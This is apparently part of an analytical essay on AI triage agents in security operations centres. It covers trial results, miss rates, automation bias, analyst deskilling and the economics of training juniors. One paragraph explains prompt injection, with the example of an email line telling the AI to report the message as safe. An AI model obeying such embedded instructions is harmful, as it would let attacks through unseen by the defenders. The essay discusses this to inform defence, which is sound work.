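The results on accuracy are less clear. The Alliance announced that the agent's users were 22% more accurate on the first alert and 29% more accurate on the second. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the scores as 97% against 86% and 85% against 81%, improvements of 13% and 5%. The Alliance may have used a different measure in its announcement. If the scores are the share of people who reached the right answer, and the groups were the same size, the margin of error is about 9 points for the 11-point gap and about 12 points for the 4-point gap, so the second gap could easily be due to chance.

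Both alerts had already reached the stage where a person needs to confirm an attack, so the trial tested something closer to Tier 2 investigation than to Tier 1 triage.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft trial in which 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that the company's employees had reported as suspicious. Of these, 52 worked without AI, 56 saw an AI agent's verdict and explanation for each email, and 59 got the emails in the agent's order, with the suspected phishing first, but didn't know that AI was involved.

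Microsoft's headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute. Bono attributes 83% of that gain to emails the analysts didn't have to read. The product closes whatever it considers harmless, so Bono calculated the 6.5 as if analysts had seen only the emails that the agent flagged. The figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. If the agent catches 80% of phishing, 80% of its warnings are correct, and a fifth of the emails are phishing, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

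When analysts judged all 25 emails, the agent saved them little time. Those who saw its verdicts took about 50 minutes and those without AI took about 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (Bono labels the times as seconds per email, but they add up only as minutes, since five phishing emails at 2.8 minutes and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 come to 50.) Analysts with the agent spent longer on the phishing emails and probably a little less on the rest. The small overall saving fits Swimlane's survey, in which only a minority reported saving time on triage.

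### Beginners and experts

Microsoft's first trials of its security assistant, in 2023 and 2024, suggest that AI might help beginners more than experts, which would give employers more reason to hire beginners. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, by Edelman, Bono and colleagues, outside participants summarized incidents, analyzed scripts, wrote reports and chose responses. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* reports that analysts new to the career were 44% more accurate and 26% faster with the assistant. Experienced analysts were 7% more accurate and 22% faster, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security*.

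So beginners gained much more than experts in accuracy and about the same in speed. They probably had more room to improve. As an invented example, if beginners started at 50% accuracy and experts at 80%, those gains would take them to 72% and 86%, leaving beginners with AI still less accurate than experts without it. A later Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), found gains of about 35% in accuracy and 30% in time, but its participants managed company devices and accounts rather than investigating attacks.

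Language models can also help people with no security expertise. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 58 non-experts look for phishing emails or network intrusions. With a model's help, they raised fewer false alarms on the emails and missed fewer intrusions.

An employer also needs to know whether a beginner can tell when the AI is wrong. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent for a university's SOC and gave it only to the more experienced analysts, because they worried that others would overlook its errors. The experience required was modest, though, as those who got access had been there for at least six months and most of the analysts were students working part-time.

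In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts with less than a year of experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the phishing emails than others did. Bono thinks this is because junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported emails. If so, recent practice may matter more than seniority, at least for phishing, and employers could have beginners check an AI agent's phishing verdicts.

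### What analysts asked a chatbot

Logs from working SOCs show what analysts choose to do when no one is timing them, as someone would in an experiment. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. More than half of the analysts were in Tier 1.

Analysts most often asked for help with a command (31% of requests), typically what it does. Another 22% of requests were about writing, such as fixing the grammar of an incident report, and 11% were about code. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of requests. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence from AI and prefer to make the decision themselves.

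That may be true, but this chatbot also lacked the information it needed to give verdicts. It had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential data, so they would have had little reason to ask it whether a login was legitimate. Analysts may be more tempted to rely on the verdict of an agent that can search the logs and offers one without being asked.

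Use of the chatbot grew from fewer than ten questions a day in mid-2023 to more than 30 in early 2024, although one analyst asked around 600 of the questions. One person stopped using it after two wrong answers in a row, while two others continued for months despite apparent errors. Singh and colleagues didn't measure speed or accuracy, so the growth shows that some analysts found the chatbot useful but not that it improved their work.

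### An agent in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues came closer to measuring the work. Two of them worked as Tier 1 analysts at the university for 14 months and built an agent that searched the SOC's logs, looked up addresses and drafted the report an analyst files when closing a case. The agent could read data but not change anything, and a person closed every case. Six analysts used it on 108 cases between late April and July 2026.

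The researchers estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time. One analyst took a median of 7.6 minutes per case with the agent and estimated that a case took 15 minutes by hand. Another took 9.9 minutes and estimated 10 to 20 by hand. The third took 20.6 minutes and estimated 8 by hand for a routine case and 20 to 30 for a complex one, but still reported saving 10 minutes per case.

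These comparisons are rough. The recorded times included interruptions to the analysts' work, which made the agent look slower than it was. But analysts also chose which cases to give it, and they may have picked the ones it handled well. Nobody had timed the same analysts without the agent, so the estimated savings are based on their memory of how long the work used to take.

The records are better evidence of how analysts used the agent's conclusions. Analysts used at least some of the agent's text in 91% of cases but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%. The agent was unsure about 40 cases, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were the same alert, about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Such a service looks suspicious at a bank but is ordinary at a university, where students run their own devices. The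 agent had no way to look that up.

Analysts also caught a serious error in which the agent named a suspicious web domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in its search results. An analyst discovered this by asking where the domain had come from. In another case, the agent reported malware on a computer because the alert's reference links mentioned a sample of it, and the analyst closed the case as harmless.

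Banstola and colleagues take such corrections as a sign that analysts weren't trusting the agent blindly. But in all seven cases where the two flatly disagreed, the agent had called the case malicious and the analyst called it harmless. No analyst changed any of the agent's 38 harmless verdicts to malicious. The agent may have been right about all 38, which is quite possible when attacks are so rare, or the analysts may have missed something. No independent analyst rechecked the cases.

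Analysts used the agent on only three cases in the first four weeks. Then the researchers added screenshots of the pages where the agent had found its evidence. Over the last four weeks, analysts used it for 48% of all cases. A screenshot lets an analyst quickly confirm that a lookup happened, but it doesn't help them notice a search that the agent should have run and didn't.

Vendors report larger savings. According to Microsoft (2026), its phishing agent saves analysts at St. Luke's University Health Network, an American hospital group, more than 200 hours a month. That is enough time to check about 400 emails by hand at 30 minutes each, the upper limit Microsoft has given, or more than 5,000 at 2.3 minutes each, the average for analysts without AI in Microsoft's own trial. Real emails must take longer than those in the trial, which supplied the evidence ready-made, but a claim of hours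 saved still depends heavily on the assumed time per case.

Microsoft also cites "independent" trials in which the agent made verdicts 77% more accurate. Bono, who works for Microsoft, reports the same figure for a score that combines the share of phishing caught with the share of warnings that were correct. This figure also depends on the assumption that the agent makes no mistakes.

Arctic Wolf, also a vendor, says its agents resolve 60% of investigations without a person. That figure measures the share of cases the agents finished, so an agent that closed every alert without reading it would score 100%.

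### How often agents miss attacks

Tsegai and colleagues tested AI agents on 1,247 alerts from replayed network activity. They already knew that 225 of the alerts came from an attack, so they could count how many of those each agent missed. They tried five common ways of organizing an agent, all running on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best missed 40% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70%.

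The agents often closed a case because a search had returned nothing. One common design runs a search, reads the result and then chooses the next search. It dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches came back empty, but only 30% when at least one found something. An empty result may mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own verdict reduced accuracy. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

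Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent in which one part proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first part's reasoning, and a third decides. The agent also requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate one. With the same model, it missed only seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and passed 18.4% of all alerts to a person. This suggests that an agent's organization can matter as much as its model. But 220 of the attack alerts came from an intruder scanning a website for weak spots, so the 3.1% miss rate may not hold for attacks that use a stolen password.

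Newer models have also done well on a simpler task. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 recognized 48 of 50 real attacks and dismissed all 50 false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized all 50 attacks in that set but only four of five in another set. These samples are small, and two misses in 50 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 1% to 13%. Both models date from 2025, and their successors may miss fewer attacks.

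### When the advice is wrong

Microsoft's phishing trial is the most direct test of whether analysts notice an attack that the agent missed. The agent had made no errors on the original emails, so Bono created some. Each analyst's 25 emails included one phishing email that the agent had supposedly cleared, with a plausible explanation taken from a similar harmless email.

Of the analysts who saw the false verdict, 46% (about 26 of 56) accepted it and missed the attack, compared with 17% (about 9 of 52) of those working without AI. The margin of error on the 29-point difference is about 17 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

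These analysts had reason to trust the agent, however. Bono had told them, correctly, that its "harmless" verdicts were right about 95% of the time. Seeing the verdicts also helped them recognize harmless emails. They judged 86% of these correctly, compared with 65% for analysts without AI. Over the 19 harmless emails in each queue, that means about four fewer false alarms, against 0.29 more missed attacks. The trial gave analysts four points for recognizing a phishing email and one for recognizing a harmless email, so on average they scored higher by trusting the agent, though a company that lost its payroll data to a missed email might weigh the errors differently.

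When the agent made the opposite error and called a harmless email phishing, 54% of the analysts who saw its verdict agreed, while 48% of those without AI made the same mistake, a difference well within chance. Bono argues from this that analysts don't automatically accept the agent's warnings. He also concludes that there is little point in showing them the emails it has cleared, since they will mostly agree anyway. That second conclusion is hard to accept, because more than half of the analysts did catch the error when the agent cleared a phishing email, and nobody would have caught it if the agent had closed the email on its own.

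The result seems at odds with Swimlane's survey, in which 92% of respondents were confident they could identify a wrong recommendation. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in the Cloud Security Alliance's trial, where both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, but their accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. Participants corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably. Both conditions are common in a busy SOC whose analysts like their new tools.

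Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker for experts doing their own kind of work. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), cadets at West Point, the American military academy, had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on an easy task.

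*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that medical experts who estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This isn't directly comparable to the 46%, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. The experts had also made their own estimate before seeing the AI's, while Microsoft's analysts saw the verdict from the start. Those analysts were also professionals doing a familiar task, and their pay depended on accuracy, so expertise isn't a complete defense against wrong AI advice.

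Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The practitioners worried more about missing attacks because of over-reliance on AI than about false alarms, which have long been the main complaint in such interviews. Most wanted language models for repetitive work such as writing reports but rejected them for core decisions such as analyzing an incident.

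### A thousand alerts, ten attacks

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks. An agent triages all of them, closes those it classifies as harmless and escalates the rest. If it misses 5% of attacks, it wrongly closes an average of one attack per 2,000 alerts, rising to one per 1,000 if it misses 10%.

A reviewer then checks one closed alert in 20, chosen at random, so each missed attack has a 5% chance of being checked. On average, even a perfect reviewer would find one missed attack in every 40,000 alerts with the better agent and one in every 20,000 with the worse one. For each attack found, an average of 19 others would go unnoticed.

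Real reviewers aren't perfect. In Microsoft's trial, analysts caught 54% of the wrongly cleared emails when they could see the agent's verdict and 83% when they worked without AI. Applied to 100,000 alerts, of which 1,000 are attacks, those rates give the following averages:

| Attacks the agent misses | Wrongly closed | In the reviewer's sample | Found, verdict hidden | Found, verdict shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
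| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 100 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

Reviewers find about 50% more misses when the verdict is hidden, and the only drawback is the time the review takes. But they find at most one in 20 misses whether or not they can see the verdict.

A clean review is also weak evidence that the agent is working well. At 1,000 alerts a day, an agent that misses 10% of attacks would wrongly close alerts for 30 real attacks in a month, and there is a 21% chance that none of them would be in the sample. For an agent that misses 5%, the chance is 46%, so a manager can't tell the two agents apart from one month with no errors in the sample.

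Checking every closed alert would find many more of the agent's misses. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* reports a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, in which 57% of teams that use AI in the SOC still have a person review every verdict. If those reviewers see the agent's verdicts and perform like Microsoft's analysts, they catch about half of its misses. Reviewing every verdict also uses up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

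Human analysts miss attacks too. In Microsoft's trial, analysts without AI caught 79% of phishing emails. At that rate, they would find about eight of the ten attacks if they had time to read all 1,000 alerts. An agent that misses 10% would forward nine to analysts. Analysts in the trial confirmed 88% of the phishing that the agent had correctly flagged, so they would confirm about eight of those nine. The SOC would catch about as many attacks as before, while its analysts read far fewer alerts.

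But the agent's misses could be more dangerous than people's. Another analyst may catch an email that a tired colleague missed, but an email that fools an agent will probably fool it again, and attackers can learn from that. Several of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed brought up prompt injection without being asked. In this attack, someone hides instructions to the AI in the material it reads, such as a line in an email telling it to report the message as safe.

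A SOC could find more missed attacks per review by starting with the cases its AI agent closed after finding no records. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, about 18% of the cases that the five common designs closed this way were attacks, roughly twice the rate among the other cases they closed. The SOC could also stage its own attacks to measure the agent's miss rate directly, without waiting years for real attacks to appear in the sample. If the agent misses 10% of attacks, a hundred staged attacks would estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points.

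## Whether analysts still learn when AI does the routine work

Analysts who review the cases a SOC's AI has closed must be able to recognize an attack, a skill analysts used to learn by triaging alerts. In Swimlane's survey, 24% of respondents said AI was limiting their skills, yet 91% of that group were more satisfied with their jobs. This may be because people can enjoy work that teaches them little, as an experiment with programmers suggests.

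### Programmers learning a new tool

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, and could use written instructions and search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

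The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The programmers with the assistant took about 23 minutes on average and the others about 25, a difference well within chance. Anthropic sells AI for programming, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

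Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. The scores differed most on debugging questions. The closest equivalent in a SOC is working out where an AI agent's investigation went wrong, and employers will need that skill most if agents do the triage.

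How people used the assistant mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check or fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
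| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33%. The other 12 averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers who had no AI. Participants chose how to use AI, so these scores don't establish that asking it for explanations does no harm. The programmers who asked about concepts may have been stronger or more curious to begin with. If so, they would probably have beaten the no-AI group's average without AI, and only matching it could mean they learned less.

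After the quiz, the programmers without AI rated their own learning higher than the AI users did, while both groups said they had enjoyed the tasks. Some AI users said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. So people can notice that they are learning less and still enjoy the work, like the 24% in Swimlane's survey. The 62% who said AI was helping their skills may be right, but they can't know how much they would have learned over the same months without it.

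### Doctors after the AI is switched off

The programmers failed to gain a skill, but AI might also make people lose one they already have. Budzyń and colleagues investigated this in a study published in 2025 in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes how they studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

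Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, suspected that over-reliance on AI partly explained the drop, according to Fortune (2025). But the study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the mix of patients may have changed. For example, if doctors used the AI on the patients most likely to have growths, the other patients would have had fewer to find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

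A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a growth of at least five millimeters. For the six experienced doctors, this rate barely changed, from 28.3% before to 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate was 36.3% after the AI was removed, but their patients had also changed, and after adjusting for this, they were no better than at the start.

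The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the one in Poland, but they are compatible with a small drop. The Polish drop may itself be small, since its margin of error runs from under two percentage points to more than ten. I'm inclined to treat the Polish result as a warning that still needs confirming.

The Norwegian trial offers only limited reassurance about beginners. About 17 months passed between its first and last phases, and a fairly new doctor would be expected to improve in that time. Pedersen and colleagues had no group of beginners who practised without AI, so they couldn't tell whether the AI held anyone back. Three of the seven also did only 14 to 25 procedures after losing the AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a much smaller Polish study,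 reports better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but its six doctors could have differed for many other reasons.

### How far this applies to a SOC

A doctor using AI still looks at every image, and the programmers still had to ask for the code. An AI SOC agent closes a harmless phishing report before any analyst has seen it, so a junior analyst may get no practice from the case. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, for the same reason.

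On the other hand, the programmers in the trial spent an hour on a tool that most of them would never need again. An analyst who expects to see the same kind of alert tomorrow has a reason to remember how it works, and may have a senior colleague to ask. An agent can also help by including details in its case note that a junior might otherwise take weeks to find out, such as which machine runs the weekly scan. A security version of the trial could test whether the junior still remembers such details a month later, with the agent switched off.

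Microsoft's trials of its security assistant don't show whether analysts still learn, because the beginners who became more accurate were using the assistant when they were tested. Shen and Tamkin describe earlier research in which AI helped consultants with no technical background do data science, but the improvement disappeared when they lost access to the AI. The same could be true of new analysts, and an employer who looked only at their output wouldn't notice.

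### How juniors pay for their training

All of this concerns people who already have a job, but employers must also decide whether to hire beginners. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano makes a worrying argument about that decision. He starts from Gary Becker's observation that companies are reluctant to teach skills that are useful everywhere, because a rival can hire the person as soon as the training is over.

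Many professions get around this by having juniors do useful routine work while they learn. A law firm, for example, bills clients for a new lawyer's contract reviews. The lawyer accepts lower pay than the work would otherwise justify, and the difference covers the training. If AI can review contracts for almost nothing, the junior can no longer pay for training this way.

Tier 1 triage fits this description well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a junior analyst costs a SOC $80,000 a year and does triage that the SOC would otherwise have to buy for $70,000. Training takes two years. If an AI agent can then do the same triage for $15,000, the junior's work saves the SOC only $15,000.

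| Invented example | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the junior, per year | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Value of the junior's triage, per year | $70,000 | $15,000 |
| Net cost of two years' training | $20,000 | $130,000 |
| Gain needed per year if the analyst then stays three years | $6,700 | $43,300 |
| The same if half of the juniors leave after training | $13,300 | $86,700 |

The "gain needed" is how much more the trained analyst's work must be worth than the analyst's pay. Before AI, almost any competent analyst would meet that requirement. After AI, the SOC would need someone whose work is worth $43,300 a year more than their pay, and such a person would soon get a better offer elsewhere.

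Training the junior might still be worthwhile for the industry as a whole. Suppose a trained analyst produces $200,000 more over those years than an untrained person with the same AI. That justifies spending $130,000. But much of the $200,000 goes to the analyst in higher pay, or to whichever rival hires them. If the SOC that did the training can expect to keep $50,000, it would have hired the junior before AI but won't now. The industry can therefore run short of senior analysts even if every SOC makes this calculation correctly.

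In principle, the junior could bring the SOC's yearly loss back down to $10,000 by working for less, but would have to cost $25,000 instead of $80,000. Few graduates could live on that, and a bank is unlikely to lend them the difference because skills can't serve as collateral.

### When the argument fails

In the example, the SOC would hire again if the two years of training cost it no more than $50,000. AI could lower the cost to that level by making juniors more useful. If a junior with AI did other work worth $40,000 a year, such as investigating cases that the agent couldn't settle, the SOC would break even. This seems plausible, since beginners gained more accuracy than experts in Microsoft's trials.

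Faster learning would also help. At a net cost of $65,000 a year, the SOC could afford about nine months of training. A junior with an AI tutor and a good collection of past cases might finish in that time, but Shen and Tamkin's results show that access to AI alone doesn't guarantee it.

Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, analyze the same bargain mathematically and find that faster training can also hurt the employer. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), the master in their model profits from the apprentice's cheap labor and therefore prefers a long apprenticeship. When AI takes over the simple work, juniors start at a higher level and finish sooner, which leaves the master less time to profit. Faster training therefore harms an employer who makes money on juniors. It helps one who loses money on them, as a SOC whose AI does the triage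 probably does.

The model's main result is that an apprenticeship is sure to be worthwhile if a fully trained person using AI produces more than e (about 2.72) times what AI produces alone. Suppose AI alone does security work worth $50,000 a year, and an experienced analyst using it produces $150,000. The ratio is 3, so training meets the threshold. If AI improves and produces $70,000 alone, but the analyst's output with AI stays the same, the ratio falls to about 2.1. Training might still be worthwhile, but that's no longer certain. A SOC should therefore care more about how much a senior analyst adds to its AI agent than about how good the agent is.

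Becker's poaching problem may also be milder in a SOC than in a law firm. A rival that hires an analyst benefits from their knowledge of phishing, but gains little from their knowledge of which servers behave oddly on the last day of the month. Employers can therefore expect to keep more of the benefit from teaching analysts about their own network. However, they could hire an experienced analyst and teach them the network in a few months, which would not help beginners.

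The argument also assumes that the industry will keep needing human experts. If AI becomes good enough to handle nearly every incident and check its own work, a SOC that stops training juniors saves money by not teaching a skill it won't need. I don't think employers can count on this, partly because they would find out they were wrong only after their senior staff had left. Garicano wants any remedy to allow for AI that keeps improving, since people will need more and more skill to supervise it.

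### Who learns from whom

Training can get worse even if companies hire as many juniors as before. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) describes a model in which juniors learn from the expert they work beside, and each expert needs several juniors for routine tasks. When machines take over some of these tasks, the best experts need fewer juniors. The juniors they no longer need work with weaker experts instead, learn less, and later pass on less to juniors of their own.

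In Ide's model, output grows each generation by a factor of n^θ, where n is the number of juniors per expert and θ reflects how much better the best experts are than the rest. With Ide's illustrative values of 0.5 for θ and 1.7 juniors per expert, output grows by 30% per generation. If automation cut the number of juniors to 1.2 per expert, growth would fall to about 10%. Output would still jump at first because machines do the routine tasks better, so the slower growth would take years to show. These numbers describe a hypothetical economy and aren't a forecast for security.

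The mechanism is plausible. Ide cites research at a large American company where young engineers received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat near experienced colleagues. Security shows a hint of such a shift too, since the triage jobs still open to complete beginners are often night shifts at outside providers. A beginner on a quiet night shift may have no senior analyst to learn from. But nobody seems to have tracked how those beginners turn out, and a busy provider with hundreds of customers could be an excellent place to learn.

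Ide also describes how the effect can reverse. If AI saves senior analysts enough supervision time, each can take on more juniors. New tasks that need people also reverse the effect, and reviewing an agent's closed cases could be one of them. Ide thinks generative AI has so far displaced juniors more than it has freed up their teachers, citing a study in which companies that adopted it cut junior employment by 9% relative to others.

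### Gartner's forecasts

Pete Shoard, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, forecasts in The Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025) that 75% of SOC teams will see their basic analysis skills erode by 2030, because business leaders will push for automation to cut costs. He expects human expertise to concentrate at vendors and outside providers, which is close to what Ide's model would predict if those firms employ the best experts.

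Shoard doesn't explain how Gartner arrived at 75%, or how much skill a team must lose to be counted. The figure could easily be too low if one analyst who can no longer read an email header is enough, but it looks high if a team has to become unable to investigate without AI. Few SOCs test their analysts without AI, so it may be impossible to tell in 2030 whether the forecast came true.

In *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, D'Hoinne and Shoard give Gartner's forecast that by 2028 a third of senior security operations jobs will stay vacant for more than a year. They blame the loss of junior jobs in which people used to gain experience. This forecast is more useful because anyone with recruitment records can check it, but its timing is doubtful. Someone who failed to get a Tier 1 job in 2025 probably wouldn't have been ready for a senior one by 2028 anyway.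 A shortage that soon would more likely come from senior staff leaving, which D'Hoinne and Shoard also mention.

Two more predictions come from Gartner reports that Strike48, a security vendor, uses in its marketing. Strike48's *The Roles Required for the AI-Enabled SOC* quotes Shoard's May 2026 forecast that security operations teams will have 50% more engineers than analysts by 2028. Job advertisements already favor engineers by a wider margin, though they don't show how many of each are employed. Elsewhere, Strike48 quotes Gartner as predicting that by 2027, 90% of successful uses of AI in cybersecurity will automate tasks or support existing processes "rather than role replacement". But if a junior analyst's role consists mostly of one task, automating that task is much the same as replacing the role.

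Gartner's advice is easier to act on than its forecasts. Gartner (2026) recommends keeping people involved in AI-supported work, and its *Top Cybersecurity Trends CISOs Must Act on in 2026* calls for a new training regime for all analysts who use AI agents. D'Hoinne and Shoard suggest that analysts regularly check some results by hand as part of both initial and continuing training, but they don't cite a trial of this practice.

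### Working the case before seeing the answer

The best-supported remedy is to have people attempt a problem before AI gives them the solution. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a paper on how companies pass on expertise, cites an experiment in which students used an AI that withheld solutions and required them to work through problems themselves. Their performance more than doubled while they had the AI, and they did no worse without it afterward. Students aren't analysts, but the design would be simple to copy. When a junior analyst opened the invoice email, the agent could offer hints but hide its verdict until the analyst had entered one.

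A SOC that hides the agent's verdicts from its junior reviewers would train them and check the agent more effectively at the same time. In the previous section's example, reviewers found about 50% more of the agent's missed attacks when they couldn't see its verdict.

However, juniors who learned only from random review would rarely see real attacks. In a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day that reviews one closed alert in 20, a junior would get 50 practice cases a day, which is plenty for learning what normal activity looks like. But if the agent misses 5% of attacks, the junior would see a real attack only about once in 40 days. They would never see the attacks the agent caught unless someone set these aside for them.

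Juniors could practice on old cases instead. *The Capability Transfer* compares this kind of training to that of historians, who learn from past decisions by reconstructing what people knew at the time. A SOC could give a junior the alert and logs from a past incident, without the outcome, and ask for a decision. The junior could then check that decision against a reliable answer, which most live triage doesn't provide. However, the logs must still exist, and cases from three years ago may teach juniors about a network that has since changed. Simulated attacks on a copy of the current network would avoid that problem but take more work to prepare.

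In the earlier example, having a junior practice by hand one day a week costs the SOC $16,000 a year and saves at most $3,000 of the agent's triage. The SOC also has to enforce the practice. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, in one study even after a warning. A busy analyst will be at least as tempted, so the SOC may have to switch the agent off during practice hours.

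*The Capability Transfer* goes further and proposes letting juniors handle on their own some of the work that AI can't yet do. That would prepare them for the jobs that are likely to remain, but the employer would have to accept worse results in the meantime. For a SOC, this could mean letting a beginner miss an attack, which few managers would agree to. A senior analyst could check each case before anyone closes it, but that would take up the senior's time.

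### Rotation and new roles

Another approach is to delay beginners' access to AI. The university SOC that built its own agent gave it only to analysts with at least six months' experience, so newcomers learned to triage by hand first. Rotation could keep analysts practicing throughout their careers, for instance with one week a month on a manual queue or a few months with the threat hunters. Both approaches seem sensible, but neither the university's researchers nor Gartner's analysts compared the skills of people who had trained this way with those of people who hadn't.

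Security Magazine recommends combining apprenticeships, structured courses, supervised work with AI and new early-career jobs. CyberProof, which runs security operations for other companies, has already replaced the three tiers with two new roles, security operator and security expert. Its general manager, Doron Davidson, describes the change in Help Net Security's *Building a SOC team that stays means giving analysts a career path* (2026). People review about 10% of the AI's investigations. Davidson says nobody has left in 18 months, whereas 8% to 16% of staff leave its traditional SOCs.

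How impressive this is depends on the size of the team, which Davidson doesn't give. If 12% of staff normally leave each year, a team of five has a 38% chance of losing nobody in 18 months, while a team of 20 has a 2% chance. Staying in a job is also better evidence of satisfaction than of skill, since an operator could be happy at CyberProof for years without becoming an expert. Davidson believes analysts leave when they stop learning. If he's right, the low turnover suggests that the operators are still learning, but a test of their skills would be stronger evidence.

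### Who should pay

Better training doesn't help if no employer wants to pay for it. Garicano points to Singapore, where the government refunds up to 90% of wage costs when companies provide certified training in judgment. In the invented example, a subsidy of half the junior's cost would be enough for the SOC to hire juniors again. But the government would also pay for some juniors whom companies would have hired anyway.

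Juniors could instead promise to stay on for lower pay after their training, an option Kellogg Insight mentions while noting its cost to the apprentice. The SOC needs another $80,000, so the analyst would earn about $27,000 a year less than rivals were offering for three years. Many would be tempted to break the agreement. Garicano also suggests that competitors train people jointly and share the cost. This suits security fairly well, because companies that poach one another's analysts would have helped pay for their training, though a company that stayed out could still hire them without contributing.

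Rayo would prefer universities to train students well enough that they are worth more than AI from their first day on the job. That would move the cost of training to students and taxpayers. Universities also can't teach what normal activity looks like on a particular employer's network.

### A trial for analysts

A security company with many new analysts could test most of these ideas. It could randomly assign half the analysts to see the agent's verdict immediately and the other half to commit to their own verdict first. After six months, all of them would investigate the same set of old cases without AI, including some that the agent had got wrong.

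If the effect were as large as in Shen and Tamkin's trial, the company would need about 29 analysts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A typical SOC is too small to run this alone, but a large outside provider or a group of SOCs that agreed on the same test could. The company should also ask the analysts how satisfied they are and how much they think they have learned. It could then see whether people like those in Swimlane's 24% and 62% groups are each right about their own skills.
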